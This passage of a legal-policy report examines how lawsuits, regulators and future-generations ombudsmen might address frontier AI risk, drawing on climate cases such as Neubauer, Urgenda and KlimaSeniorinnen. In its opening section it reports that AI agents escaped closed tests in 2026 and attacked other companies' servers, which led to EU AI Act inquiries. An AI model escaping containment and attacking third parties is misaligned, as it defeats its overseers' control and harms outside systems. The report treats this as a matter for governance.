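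By early September the Commission had asked some unnamed leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an inquiry into the break-ins. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Among other things, it asked developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

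The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. A spokesperson said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected a decision that month or in January. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales.

Whether the law covers the break-ins at all is uncertain. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for work done before a model goes on the market or into service puts the tests beyond the Commission's reach. There are at least four possible replies:

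- **Duties during development.** Under Article 55 and the EU's code of practice, developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, explains. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could count as a failure to do this. The companies could answer that the duty applies only to models that eventually reach the market.
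- **Use inside the company.** An AI system can enter service when its developer first supplies it for its own use in the EU. Pistillo argues that a company using a system internally is therefore covered, unless it built and uses the system only for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also thinks that the Act may apply to models that never reach the public. But a developer could keep such a system in California.
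- **Testing in the real world.** The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another company's servers is certainly operating in the real world. OpenAI would reply that it had planned a closed test and that the agents escaped from it.
- **Models already on sale.** A test of a released model does not come before its release, so the exemption should not apply. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

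The literal wording favors the companies when a model is unreleased and nobody has started using it for ordinary work. But the exemption makes most sense if a model under test cannot hurt anyone outside the building, and the summer's incidents showed that it can. The Court of Justice often interprets EU laws in light of their purpose, which should help the Commission.

This argument may reach the court only if OpenAI brings it. If the Commission fined the company, OpenAI could ask the court to decide how far the exemption extends. But if the Commission decided that tests were exempt and closed the file, the public would have no obvious way to contest that decision, even though it would leave the riskiest stage of development largely unsupervised.

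### Why US agencies are hard to compel

American law lets courts order a federal agency to take action it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court has interpreted this power narrowly. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose where to spend its limited resources. Courts can review such a decision if a statute specifies when the agency must act.

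In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservationists argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress had told it to keep fit for designation as wilderness. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them because a plaintiff can compel only a specific action that the law requires, and the agency had discretion over how to protect the land. A statute requiring an agency to "ensure the safe development of AI" would be hard to enforce for the same reason. A requirement to test every new frontier model within 90 days would be much easier to enforce.

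The Federal Trade Commission may act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it does not have to pursue any particular company. In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, asked the agency to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. That July, the press reported that the agency had opened an investigation, but OpenAI kept releasing models. Under *Heckler*, the nonprofit would almost certainly have lost a lawsuit to make the agency do more.

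Petitioning an agency to write a new rule is a better option, because courts can review its refusal. *Massachusetts v. EPA* began with such a petition. But the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate car emissions that it judged dangerous, and Congress has not given any agency a comparable instruction about frontier AI. The petitioner would also have to show a personal injury to sue in federal court.

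No federal agency has to approve the training or release of a frontier model, so the permits that opponents can challenge are mostly for buildings and power supplies. In July 2025 the health department in Memphis gave Elon Musk's xAI an air pollution permit to run 15 gas turbines at a data centre, and the civil rights organisation NAACP and a local group appealed. Even a complete victory would have left xAI free to train the same model with cleaner electricity.

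### Lawsuits over governments' own use of AI

Challengers have done much better when the government itself uses the technology, because human rights and data protection law bind it directly. In the Netherlands, civil society groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, a system that combined data from public bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model secret and used the system only in poorer neighbourhoods.

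In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated, and they counted that secrecy against the state. Challengers who have to prove how a system harmed them often lose because of such secrecy. The groups that sued did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly accused. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

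Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. He had no record of this because the police almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match, but they accepted that he could sue without one.

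In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the police's use of the system unlawful for three reasons. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, their privacy assessment was deficient, and they had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion was out of proportion to the benefits. They thought the effect on him was negligible, and that scanning many other people did not give it more weight. That reasoning makes diffuse harms harder to challenge, because a practice can harm each person very little and still do a great deal of damage in total. The court granted only a declaration, and the police later resumed scanning under new policies.

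In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies challenged a national digital identity system, partly because minorities who had long struggled to get identity papers might lose access to public services. In January 2020 the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and precise home locations, and allowed the rest only under a proper regulatory framework. The Katiba Institute then sued because officials had not assessed the privacy risks before issuing identity cards. In October 2021 a judge quashed the rollout and ordered an assessment, though the government had already registered tens of millions of people. A later government introduced a replacement, which campaigners also challenged in court.

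A duty to assess risks before using a system helps challengers because they can enforce it before anything goes wrong. They only have to show that the assessment was missing or inadequate, as they did in Kenya and Cardiff. But the agency can then write a better assessment and go ahead with the system.

Indian petitioners have found it easier to get into court than to get orders. S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, challenged the police's use of facial recognition after officers stopped him during a Covid lockdown in 2021, told him to remove his mask and photographed him. The state's high court asked the government to respond in January 2022, but no ruling appears to have been reported. In Delhi, the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the television journalist Rajat Sharma asked the High Court to make the government regulate realistic fake images and recordings, known as deepfakes. In November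 2024 the judges told the government to appoint the members of a committee on deepfakes and asked for a report within three months. The government introduced labelling rules for AI-generated content in February 2026, though it is hard to say how much the petitions contributed.

Another petitioner wanted the government to block DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, because of the risk to users' data. In February 2025 the Delhi High Court declined to speed up the case, remarking that people who considered the chatbot harmful did not have to use it. That may be a fair answer to a user worried about their data, but avoiding a chatbot would not protect anyone from an epidemic it had helped someone start.

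## Claims brought in the name of future generations

Courts in several countries have heard cases about harm that will fall mostly on people who are children today or not yet born. Nearly all concern forests or the climate, and nearly all the defendants are governments. A few claimants have sued on behalf of the unborn, but far more have been young people suing over harm they expect later in their own lives. In Europe, associations have recently had more success than individuals.

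### Suing for people not yet born

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, with their parents and an environmental organisation, asked a court to order the environment secretary to cancel every logging licence in the country. They said the Philippines had lost nearly all of the 16 million hectares of rainforest it had 25 years earlier. About 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained, while the licences covered 3.89 million hectares. The children claimed to represent "their generation as well as generations yet unborn". A trial judge dismissed the case.

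In *Oposa vs. Factoran*, the Philippine Supreme Court revived a lawsuit brought by children. Writing for the court, Davide (1993) saw no difficulty in letting them sue for later generations. The country's constitution recognises a right to a "balanced and healthful ecology", and he reasoned that each generation has a duty to the next to preserve that ecology. The children were also carrying out this duty when they asserted their own right.

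The outcome in *Oposa* did not depend on whether unborn generations could sue, because the children could already sue for themselves. The government had not disputed that they could bring a class suit. The ruling did not cancel any licences; the court told the children they would have to add the licence holders as defendants, and they do not appear to have taken the case much further. Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed with the result, but thought the right to a healthy ecology was so broad that plaintiffs should have to identify a more specific rule. A right to be safe from AI would raise the same problem.

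Since 2010, Philippine court rules have let any citizen sue on behalf of unborn generations to enforce environmental law. Justice Marvic Leonen objected to such suits in a 2014 case about an American warship that ran aground on a reef. A judgment in a class suit binds the whole class, so people not yet born could lose their rights because someone argued badly for them. He would have allowed these suits only under narrow conditions, including that nobody in the represented group could have a competing interest and that a catastrophe was imminent. An AI case would struggle to meet the first condition. Few people born in 2100 will want a hotter climate, but many might value medicines that AI had helped to discover, so an AI company could also claim to speak for them.

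In April 2018, Colombia's Supreme Court ruled for 25 children and young adults who complained that deforestation in the Colombian Amazon had risen by 44 percent in a year, although the government had promised to end it. They used a *tutela*, a fast procedure that protects a person's own fundamental rights. The court accepted the case because deforestation threatened their lives and health. It then said that future generations also have environmental rights, which limit what people may do now, and it declared the Amazon itself a holder of rights. It gave the government five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" to protect the forest. Officials missed the deadline, and deforestation stayed high for years.

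### Young people whose own future is at stake

The young Germans who brought the *Neubauer* case did not need the unborn. They challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, but set no annual limits after that. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises the ruling, whose central argument has five steps:

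1. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the climate. Parliament had defined this as keeping global warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so a temperature limit implies a fixed total that people may still emit. Government advisers put Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.
3. The 2019 law allowed Germany to use up most of that budget by 2030, leaving less than 1 billion tonnes.
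4. Once the budget ran low, the constitution itself would require harsh restrictions on driving, heating, building and almost everything else that causes emissions.
5. Nobody can take the emissions back, so the law was already determining how harsh those restrictions would be. It therefore affected the young people's freedom now, and by 2031 it might be too late to sue.

The judges required parliament to spread the burden fairly over time. They held that a future harm can be a present violation, at least where people cannot later reverse the course of events. They also held that a complainant need not be affected differently from everyone else, and expressly contrasted this with the EU courts' approach in *Carvalho*.

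Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that unborn people and future generations have no fundamental rights yet. The state has a duty to protect them, but nobody can enforce it on their behalf. The court did not let two environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature". It let people in Bangladesh and Nepal argue that Germany had failed to protect them from climate change. They could not argue that Germany had burdened their future freedom, because German restrictions would never apply to them.

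The victory was narrower than the court's reasoning suggests. The judges faulted parliament only for not planning adequately for the years after 2030. They did not find that Germany had failed to protect anyone's life or health, or that the 2030 target was too weak. Parliament responded within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65 percent. Campaigners filed a new complaint in September 2024 with more than 54,000 claimants. Germanwatch's *Securing the Fundamental Rights of Tomorrow* reports that the court asked the government for its views in August 2025.

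South Korea's climate law had a similar gap, with no targets for 2031 to 2049. Nineteen young people filed a complaint in March 2020, and the court later joined their case with three others, according to the campaign group Solutions for Our Climate (2024). The first claimant in one of those three was a foetus nicknamed Woodpecker, who was born long before the ruling. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) found the gap unconstitutional. *Ruling Requires South Korean Government to Review Climate Targets* (Davies, Kang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the decision was unanimous and that legislators had until February 2026 to amend the law. The court left the 2030 target in place.

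In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a law that forbade state agencies to consider greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as mines. They relied on Montana's constitution, which guarantees a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". The state replied that climate change affects everyone in Montana, not only the plaintiffs. In December 2024 the Montana Supreme Court held that the right belongs to every person, so each person suffers a concrete injury when the state violates it. The judges said that if widely shared injuries did not count, nobody could challenge the most harmful government actions.

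The plaintiffs had to prove only that the law had interfered with their constitutional right by keeping agencies from examining emissions, not that it had warmed the planet. The judges rejected the argument that other places would keep polluting anyway, comparing it to jumping off a bridge because everyone else has. Justice Dirk Sandefur was more doubtful. He found the plaintiffs' standing "minimally sufficient" and thought climate policy belonged to national and international politics, according to Explore Big Sky's *Montana Supreme Court sides with youth plaintiffs in landmark climate lawsuit*. The ruling lets agencies study emissions but does not by itself close a mine. Thirteen of the plaintiffs have since filed a second case to enforce the ruling, according to Our Children's Trust, the law firm that represents them.

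### Associations that need no victim

The Dutch foundation Urgenda won the first big climate case against a government. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Dutch law allowed Urgenda to sue on behalf of the country's residents. An appeals court had seen no need to decide whether Urgenda could also represent future generations, because people already alive would suffer from climate change.

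The question was harder for the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, because it does not accept suits on behalf of the public at large. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly Swiss women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves endangered them. The judges set separate tests for individuals and associations.

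An individual must face a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change, and must have a pressing need for protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. The court called this threshold "especially high". An association must satisfy three conditions:

- It must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there.
- Its statutes must commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country.
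- It must be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people whom climate change threatens.

The four women's individual claims failed. The court accepted that heatwaves made their lives worse and that older women are at particular risk, but belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. None of the women had shown that she had a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve. One had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat. The association's claim succeeded because it did not have to show that any of its members would pass the test for individuals. The court then found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because the country had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit.

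So 2,000 women could complain as an association about a danger that apparently none of them could complain about alone. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) contrasts the high bar for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for associations. The court defended the difference on practical grounds. Hearing everyone affected by climate change would mean hearing the whole population, but hearing nobody would let even obvious government failures escape review. The court also thought associations could speak for people who will bear the worst effects but have little political influence now. However, it said states owe their legal duties under the human rights convention to people already alive.

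Later rulings have also admitted organisations but not individuals. In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (October 2025), the European court admitted two organisations that objected to oil exploration in the Barents Sea but rejected six individuals. The organisations lost, although the court said that a state must assess a project's climate effects, including those from burning the oil, before it allows production. In a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire, a court in The Hague first refused to admit individual islanders, then ruled for Greenpeace in January 2026 and ordered the Netherlands to set binding emissions targets.

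### The end of *Juliana*

In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in *Juliana v. United States* for promoting fossil fuels. They claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life, and wanted a judge to order a plan to reduce emissions. In January 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of them had been injured and that federal policy had probably contributed. But it ruled by two votes to one that a court could not redress their injuries, because a judge would have had to supervise the country's energy policy for decades. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches.

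The young people narrowed their request to a declaration that the government was violating their rights. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed anyway in 2024, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025. That October, a federal judge in Montana reluctantly dismissed *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a similar challenge to President Trump's energy orders. He found that the young plaintiffs had shown injury, but felt bound by *Juliana* on the remedy.

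*Juliana* is a discouraging precedent for lawsuits asking a federal judge to make the government produce a national AI safety plan. A suit with a narrower target would have a better chance. If Congress barred agencies from considering catastrophic risks when buying AI systems, for example, a court could strike down the ban, as Montana's courts did in *Held* with the state's ban on studying emissions. But the challengers in *Held* relied on an environmental right in Montana's constitution, and the federal constitution contains no such right.

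### Two international opinions in 2025

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing obligations, not as a separate duty that someone could enforce for the unborn. Whether individuals can bring claims depends on the particular treaties that protect them.

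The court was more generous to states, holding that each owes the duty to protect the climate to all the others. Even a state that has suffered no injury may therefore demand that another stop a breach and promise not to repeat it, but it may not claim compensation for itself. This partly solves the problem of diffuse harm, because a state can bring a claim even if it was harmed no more than any other.

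An AI case would still need a similar duty, and no treaty on frontier AI clearly provides one. But general international law requires states to prevent serious cross-border environmental harm, and that duty might cover some AI disasters. The court can also decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general.

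The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said more about people not yet born in its advisory opinion, also issued in July 2025. It recognised a right to a healthy climate that protects present and future generations, and urged states to make public interest cases easier to bring. By four votes to three, it also said that the ban on irreversible damage to the ecosystem on which life depends is a rule of international law that no treaty can override. An AI catastrophe would not necessarily break that rule, because an engineered disease could kill most people without causing such damage. The United States has never joined the human rights treaty that this court enforces.

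### Whether the argument works for AI

Climate claimants could rely on a state duty, a measurable quantity, and accepted science linking that quantity to harm. For AI, the duty seems the easiest of the three to find, at least in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights repeated in the Swiss case that states must regulate dangerous activities according to the risk involved, including by licensing and supervising them. The United Kingdom would be a natural defendant, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the country does not license frontier models.

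A British association could argue that this failure to regulate endangers people's lives. But the European court designed its lenient test for climate cases and might not extend it to AI. Individuals would probably do worse than the Swiss women. The women could at least show that heat is more dangerous for the old, whereas nobody is especially exposed to a catastrophe that kills everyone.

German constitutional law offers another basis for a claim. In *Neubauer*, the Federal Constitutional Court said that fundamental rights require protection from environmental degradation "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", quoting its 2010 decision on the particle collider near Geneva. Someone worried about AI could use records of agents that had escaped from tests to explain the feared disaster better than the complainant in the collider case did. The court would still leave the government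 a lot of freedom to choose its response.

The danger from AI models is harder to measure than the harm from carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. Developers can count the computing power they use to train a model, and EU law already uses it as a threshold, but two models trained with equal computing power may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

The science of AI risk is also less settled than climate science. Judges in climate cases relied on the UN's climate panel, which could estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions would cause. The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which a group of governments commissioned. Its January 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible while others considered it likely. The Hugging Face attack has since made the danger look less hypothetical,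 but a judge cannot infer from it how likely a permanent loss of control is.

German law requires legislators to take account of even "mere indications" of serious or irreversible harm to the environment, if these are reliable enough. But the rule protects the natural foundations of life, so it would suit a case about an engineered crop disease better than one about AI systems that run the economy.

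An irreversible loss of control over AI cannot simply take the place of the spent carbon budget. Each tonne of emissions always uses up part of the budget, whereas a risky training run may use up nothing. The next generation may be no less free if control is never lost, and a court order will probably come too late if it is. The budget matters a great deal to the German argument, as the same court showed in January 2022 when it refused to hear complaints that individual German states had weak climate laws or none, because no one had assigned those states a budget of their own.

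The argument might work better if the claimants challenged growing dependence on AI. Suppose a government lets banks, hospitals and power companies replace their staff and older systems with AI agents that nobody can reliably correct. Every replacement makes it harder to switch the agents off. If the agents later proved dangerous, the state might have to shut them down suddenly to protect lives, and people would lose access to their money, medical care and heating. As in *Neubauer*, what the government permitted today would make later restrictions harsher. A court could measure this dependence, for example by asking how many hospitals could work for a week without AI.

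This argument is still weaker than the climate case, because the German constitution was certain to require deep cuts in emissions, while AI agents may turn out to be safe. A hospital can also rebuild its older systems, given enough time and money. But the idea of protecting freedom over time has spread beyond the climate. Waldhoff's *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom* discusses it in relation to Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing, although debt, like emissions, can be counted.

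Governments would surely argue that other countries will build dangerous AI anyway. Dutch, German and Montanan judges rejected this argument in climate cases because every tonne of emissions adds to warming. The argument may sometimes fail for AI too. If five developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 4.9 percent, and stopping one developer would reduce it to about 3.9 percent. But if the remaining developers hired that developer's staff and built the same model, the risk would hardly change.

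Claimants would probably have to sue governments, because most of these duties do not bind companies directly, as Tamlyn Hunt found when he invoked Hawaii's constitution. Dutch law is an exception, but in November 2024 an appeals court overturned the order that Shell cut its emissions by 45 percent. The court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit emissions, but it could not use the science to set a percentage for one company. A Dutch judge might similarly accept that an AI developer must reduce the risk of catastrophe but be unable to decide which models the developer must not train.

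Even if a claim like the German one succeeded completely, it would create only a duty to plan and would not stop a training run. Parliament might have to decide in advance what it will require of companies before they build much more capable systems, which would still be useful.

### Whether people who do not exist can have rights

The simplest objection to suing on behalf of future generations is that a right has to belong to somebody. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek's *Justice, Posterity, and the Environment* (2001) argues that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights. On this view, a lawyer who claims to represent future generations has no client, though we may still have a moral obligation to consider them.

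One reply is that the right only has to exist when the harm arrives. Someone who hides a bomb in a school, timed to explode in ten years, wrongs the children it kills even if none of them was alive when he planted it. Courts have accepted something similar, as in *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), where the Illinois Supreme Court let a child sue because her mother had been given the wrong type of blood at age 13, years before the child was conceived. But this reply supports compensation better than prevention. The child could sue because she had been born, whereas someone who wants to stop an AI model must sue before its victims exist.

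Trust law is a partial precedent, because a court can appoint someone to protect the interests of unborn grandchildren in a family fortune. But those grandchildren have a defined share of identifiable property, and the court chooses their representative. Some countries have created permanent offices that try to provide such a representative for future generations as a whole.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a deeper difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on exactly when parents conceive. A major change in energy or technology policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have been born. Suppose a woman born in 2150 lives under AI systems that nobody can correct. She could not say she would have been better off if governments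 had been more careful in the 2020s, because then she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say their carelessness harmed her.

Parfit still thought a choice could be wrong even if it made no particular person worse off. His view fits the German court's position quite well, because the state's duty to future generations does not depend on who they will be. His view also leaves nobody who can sue. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss tried to fill this gap in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) by arguing that rights belong to each generation as a group, whoever its members turn out to be. Others argue that a right sets a minimum standard. If everyone is entitled to live under institutions that people can change, then the woman born in 2150 has been denied her right even though she owes her existence to the people who denied it.

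The last reply seems the most promising for a case about loss of control, because it does not require a comparison with the life she would otherwise have had. But it works only if the law grants such a right, and most constitutions do not mention the unborn. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, finds weaknesses in the German court's account of freedom over time and asks whether the law can recognise obligations to people who will hold rights only later.

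The non-identity problem does not affect a child who is alive today, which is a good reason to choose young claimants. Many AI forecasts also concern the next few years or decades, well within a child's lifetime. In claims about human extinction, living claimants may be the only ones available. The replies about future rights assume that somebody will eventually be born to hold them, but if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no later generation whose rights it had violated.

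## Ombudsmen, commissioners and guardians for future generations

Some countries have appointed officials to speak for people who are not yet born. Most can demand documents and give advice. A few could also delay a decision or take it to court, but none could order anyone to act differently. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, usually can't give orders either. But complaining to one can be much easier than suing. The European Ombudsman, for example, does not require complainants to have been personally harmed.

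| Office | Obtain information | Advise | Delay a decision | Go to court | Give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Yes, from state bodies | Yes, on bills and regulations | Yes, by asking for time to prepare an opinion | No | No |
| Hungary's commissioner, 2008–2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by suspending official decisions | Yes | No |
| Hungary's deputy commissioner, since 2012 | Mainly through the chief commissioner | Yes | No | Only through the chief commissioner | No |
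| Welsh commissioner, since 2016 | Yes, from public bodies under review | Yes | No | No express power | No, but public bodies need a good reason to depart from some recommendations |
| European Ombudsman, since 1995 | Yes, from EU institutions | Yes | No | No | No |

### Israel's power of delay

In March 2001, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law creating a Commission for Future Generations. According to a paper by the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such offices, a special parliamentary committee chose a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, as commissioner. Shoham could comment on any bill or regulation he thought might harm future generations, except in defence and foreign affairs. He could also propose bills. His remit included science and technology, so it would have covered a law on AI.

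FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), a profile by a British foundation for democracy and sustainability, suggests that delay was the commissioner's most significant power. He had a right to enough time to prepare an opinion, and delay gave him the most leverage when legislators had a deadline. For example, the Knesset dissolves if it doesn't pass a budget in time, so a government near that deadline might make concessions to avoid even a short wait.

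When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset effectively closed his office by appointing no successor, and it later repealed the law. Members objected to the cost and felt that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. The second complaint suggests that the power of delay had some effect, but that power also antagonized the members who decided whether the office survived.

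A commissioner with the same powers today could delay a bill that shielded AI developers from liability, but not the release of a model, because a company's decision is not legislation.

### Hungary's stronger ombudsman

Hungary's office had more power. The campaign group Védegylet (Protect the Future) lobbied for it with strong support from President László Sólyom, according to the research project CONVERGE. Parliament created the office in 2007 and in May 2008 elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to lead it. By December he had a staff of about 40.

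According to a presentation published by the OECD, the original plan was for a broader office that would also have covered social and children's rights and examined the actions of companies and private individuals. Parliament instead created an environmental ombudsman whose powers mainly concerned state institutions. That choice is the main reason the office would make a poor model for challenging an AI company.

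*The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes the commissioner's powers as "strong and very specific". The commissioner, Fülöp, could investigate complaints, comment on draft laws, challenge environmental permits in court and call on a polluter to stop. He could also suspend an official decision if carrying it out might cause irreversible damage.

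The power to suspend decisions would suit some AI risks well, because an official can use it when a harm might be permanent, even if the harm is not certain. A US federal judge would ask whether a loss of human control over AI was "certainly impending". An official with Fülöp's power and a wider remit could ask whether anyone could undo it, and pause a permit while experts examined the evidence. This would work only where a permit is required, and in many places nobody needs one to train a model.

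One of Fülöp's early inquiries concerned a straw-burning power station planned at Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. He objected to the project, and the developer never built it. Winemakers and residents also opposed it, so it is hard to say how much his objection contributed. An interview in The Solutions Journal describes the office as an inexpensive alternative to going to court that lacks executive powers.

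Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. According to the Library of the Hungarian Parliament, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced four commissioners in January 2012, and deputies took over the work on future generations and national minorities. The government presented this change as more efficient, but critics saw it as part of a wider weakening of bodies that could restrain the government.

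One of the other three commissioners had dealt with privacy, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending his term early. EU law required the privacy regulator to be independent, but no EU law protected the ombudsman for future generations in the same way. An AI guardian created by one country's parliament would be similarly vulnerable unless a treaty or constitution guaranteed its independence.

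The deputy can still comment on draft laws and on plans that affect future generations. According to FDSD, people can also complain to the commissioner's office about public bodies, and a complaint may lead to a review by the Constitutional Court. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, still considers the Hungarian model influential at home and abroad. But the deputy has to persuade the chief commissioner before a case can go to court, and can no longer suspend a decision. The office does not appear to have formally challenged a decision about AI.

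### The Welsh duty to follow advice or explain

The Welsh commissioner has less power than Fülöp had but has lasted much longer. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The bodies listed in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing from Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service, include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the national library. The Act does not cover private companies or the British government in London, which decides most AI policy.

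The commissioner can review how well a public body takes account of long-term effects. During a review, the commissioner may require the body to provide information unless another law prohibits it. The commissioner may then recommend a course of action, according to the official notes on the Act, *Sections 20 to 22*. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the problem, and it must publish its response.

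The best-known decision that the commissioner helped to change concerned the Welsh government's plan for a £1.4 billion M4 relief road around Newport, which a planning inspector had supported. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the road would lock in car use and harm future generations. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost, adding that he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. Howe had no power to block the road. Her opposition probably contributed to the rejection, but a cheaper road might have been approved despite it.

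Residents have found the Act hard to use in court. When campaigners challenged the closure of a secondary school at Cymer Afan, a High Court judge described the Act's duties as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and thought judicial review was the wrong way to enforce them. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to a commissioner who cannot give orders.

The current commissioner, Derek Walker, called for a formal review of the Act in the first of his 2025 report's 46 recommendations to the government. The Welsh Government (2026) replied in March. The duty to follow recommendations did not strictly apply to Walker's report, because the duty covers only recommendations from the commissioner's reviews of public bodies. The Senedd's cross-party Social Justice Committee has also called for a review of the Act, Business News Wales reported.

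Walker does not appear to have used this review power against an AI system, but he could. Suppose a Welsh health board wanted AI agents to run its appointments, prescriptions and patient records, and planned to scrap its older systems. He could ask how long its hospitals could keep working if the agents had to be switched off, and recommend keeping a backup. The board would have to keep one or justify not doing so. He might find it harder to get the developer's safety tests. The board may not have them, and if it does, the developer could argue that the law of confidence prevents the board from disclosing them.

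### Malta, Scotland, the United Nations and the EU

Malta created a Guardian of Future Generations in a 2012 law on sustainable development. The guardian advises and can request information from government bodies but cannot stop a decision, and does not appear to have taken up an AI case.

Scotland has debated a commissioner for future generations for several years. The Scottish government consulted on the idea, then dropped its own bill. Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced another in 2025, when many members thought Scotland already had too many commissioners. The parliament does not appear to have passed her bill before the May 2026 election, when unfinished bills lapsed.

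The UN has not yet appointed an envoy for future generations either. In the Declaration on Future Generations, adopted in September 2024, member states only took "note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint one (United Nations, *Paragraph 32(a)*). Officials then drew up terms of reference and a budget, but the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025 (Tilbury, 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*). The UN now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and internal reforms. The envoy would support the declaration, which gives nobody authority over an AI company.

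The EU has a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, who is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. His strategy, announced in the European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), aims to make long-term thinking a habit in EU policymaking. It contains 15 key actions, according to the European Youth Portal, but Euronews' *European Commission presents intergenerational fairness strategy* (2026) describes it as non-binding. The Jesuit centre JESC, which had campaigned for a commissioner for future generations, called the strategy "a cautious first step" in its *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*.

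Micallef is a member of the European Commission and shares responsibility for its decisions, so he is not a watchdog, though his title may suggest one. He could argue in private against letting a developer keep a dangerous model on the market before the Commission decided, but he would be poorly placed to investigate the decision afterwards.

### The European Ombudsman's AI cases

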